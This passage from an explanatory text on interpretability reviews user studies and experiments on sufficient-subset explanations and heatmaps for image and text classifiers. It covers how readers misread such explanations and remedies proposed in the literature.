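Showing several subsets at once gave better results. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90 percent of a classifier's original confidence. They found about two such sets per image when the sets could not share any patches, and about five when they could share one.

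Their explanation is a graph with up to three of these sets at the top. Below each set, the graph shows how far the confidence falls as patches are removed. Sixty students, in three groups, used either this graph or one of two kinds of heatmap to predict which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would get the higher confidence. Students with the graph answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for students with the heatmaps. Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the heatmaps made no significant difference compared with no explanation.

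The task favors the graph, because the graph shows the classifier's confidence for other partly covered versions of the same photograph. In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the top sets were quicker but scored significantly lower than those who saw the full graph, so the subsets alone don't account for the whole gain. Seeing what happens when a patch is missing seems to have helped people work out how the patches combine.

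### When the highlighted region is correct

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct highlight may convey little, though the experiment did not compare subsets with scores. It gave 200 people line charts in which one short stretch, 15 percent of the line, contained either a peak or a valley. Whether it was a peak or a valley determined which of two classes a simulated AI chose. A heatmap marked the stretch, much as a small sufficient subset would.

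After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the class for 20 more. Their average accuracy was 69 percent when the heatmap was entirely in the right place, 62 percent when 85 percent of it was, 54 percent when 70 percent was and 53 percent when 55 percent was. Guessing would give 50 percent. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but the last two groups did clearly worse than the first.

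Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance. When the 51 people who saw these heatmaps were asked what the AI used, only 14 named peaks or valleys, and 31 described a wrong pattern. A highlight shows where the evidence is, but the reader still has to work out what about it matters. Some of the charts were ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, so perfect accuracy may have been impossible.

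### Subsets that people can't read

A subset that is sufficient for a model can also be meaningless to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied SIS to three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. On average, fewer than 5 percent of an image's pixels were enough for a network to be 99 percent confident.

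They then kept the 5 percent of pixels that backward search ranked highest in each test image and masked the rest. The networks' accuracy hardly changed. For the most accurate type, it was 95.2 percent on full images and 94.8 percent on masked ones. Four people who classified 100 of the masked images were right only 19.2 percent of the time. An earlier estimate put human accuracy on full images at about 94 percent.

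On ImageNet, a network needed an average of 9 percent of the pixels to be 90 percent confident, and many of these pixels were near the edges of the photograph. For a picture of a pizza, the subset was mostly the outline of the plate and the table behind it, and for a picture of a traffic light, it was sky.

One interpretation is that these explanations are bad. A photograph with 95 percent of its pixels masked is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may be arbitrary, as Hase and colleagues found for text. The networks were slightly more confident on the masked images than on the full ones. Other trained networks, including one of the same design, classified one network's subsets with only 26 to 29 percent accuracy.

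Carter and colleagues reply that the pixels contain real patterns, because new networks trained only on the 5 percent subsets were about as accurate as networks trained on full images. But this test has the same weakness as ROAR, because the search used the predicted class to choose the pixels, and their positions may encode it. Random pixels avoid this problem, and networks trained on a random 5 percent of the pixels reached 50 to 54 percent accuracy. A few scattered pixels therefore carry a lot of information, though much less than the result with the chosen pixels suggests.

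The other interpretation is that the explanations correctly expose a fault in the network. If the network recognises traffic lights by the sky, a faithful explanation has to show sky, and one that highlighted the traffic light would be falsely reassuring. Carter and colleagues take this view. They also found that misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified images, even though the networks were less confident about them and should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold. An unusually small subset was therefore a warning sign, contrary to what the preference for small subsets would suggest.

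The second interpretation is right that each subset is sufficient, since each passed the test for its network and filler. It goes too far if it means that the network ignores the pizza in the full photograph. Testing that would require changing the plate and table but not the pizza.

Two remedies, averaging several networks and randomly dropping 20 percent of the pixels in training and testing, made the subsets larger. Averaging also improved accuracy. Dropping pixels lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1 to 3 points but raised it by 5 to 6 points on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. The larger subsets after pixel dropping fit both interpretations, because this training also makes masked images more similar to the training images.

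A tiny subset can be very informative if people can read it. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a system answered "dog" when asked what animal was in a picture. The anchor, their term for a sufficient subset, was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture. Readers can see from this that the system was ignoring most of the question.

### How readers misread a subset

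The easiest mistake is to assume that features outside the subset are irrelevant. An applicant who learns that low income was enough for a refusal may conclude that the lender's rule doesn't use the district they live in. In text, leaving words out can reverse the meaning. Shen and colleagues give the example of a positive review that says a film is not life-affirming. A short rationale may keep "life-affirming" and drop "not".

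Readers may also mistake a sufficient feature for a necessary one. Hase and Bansal describe a model that rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, with "bittersweet" as the anchor. Students had to predict the model's rating after "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. The anchor gives no information about this case, because it covers only texts that contain "bittersweet". The rating became negative, so a student who wrongly thought the word was necessary would have been right by luck.

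A third mistake is to treat the subset as the only explanation. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 subset-minimal sufficient subsets, some of them very different from each other.

Better presentation can address each of these mistakes. Highlighting words within the full text, instead of hiding the rest, lets the reader notice a missing "not". A caption can state what replaced the other features and that other subsets may also be enough. The graph of patches shows alternative subsets and the effect of removing parts of them, and is the only one of these measures with experimental support here.

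Adding more explanations doesn't necessarily help. When Hase and Bansal combined LIME, Anchors and two other kinds of explanation, accuracy changed by 3.8 ± 11.1 points for film reviews and 0.3 ± 10.3 points for income. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing a second explanation that corrects a likely misreading of the first without repeating it. For the refused applicant, the first explanation could be that low income was enough for the refusal, and the second that approval would require changing both income and district.
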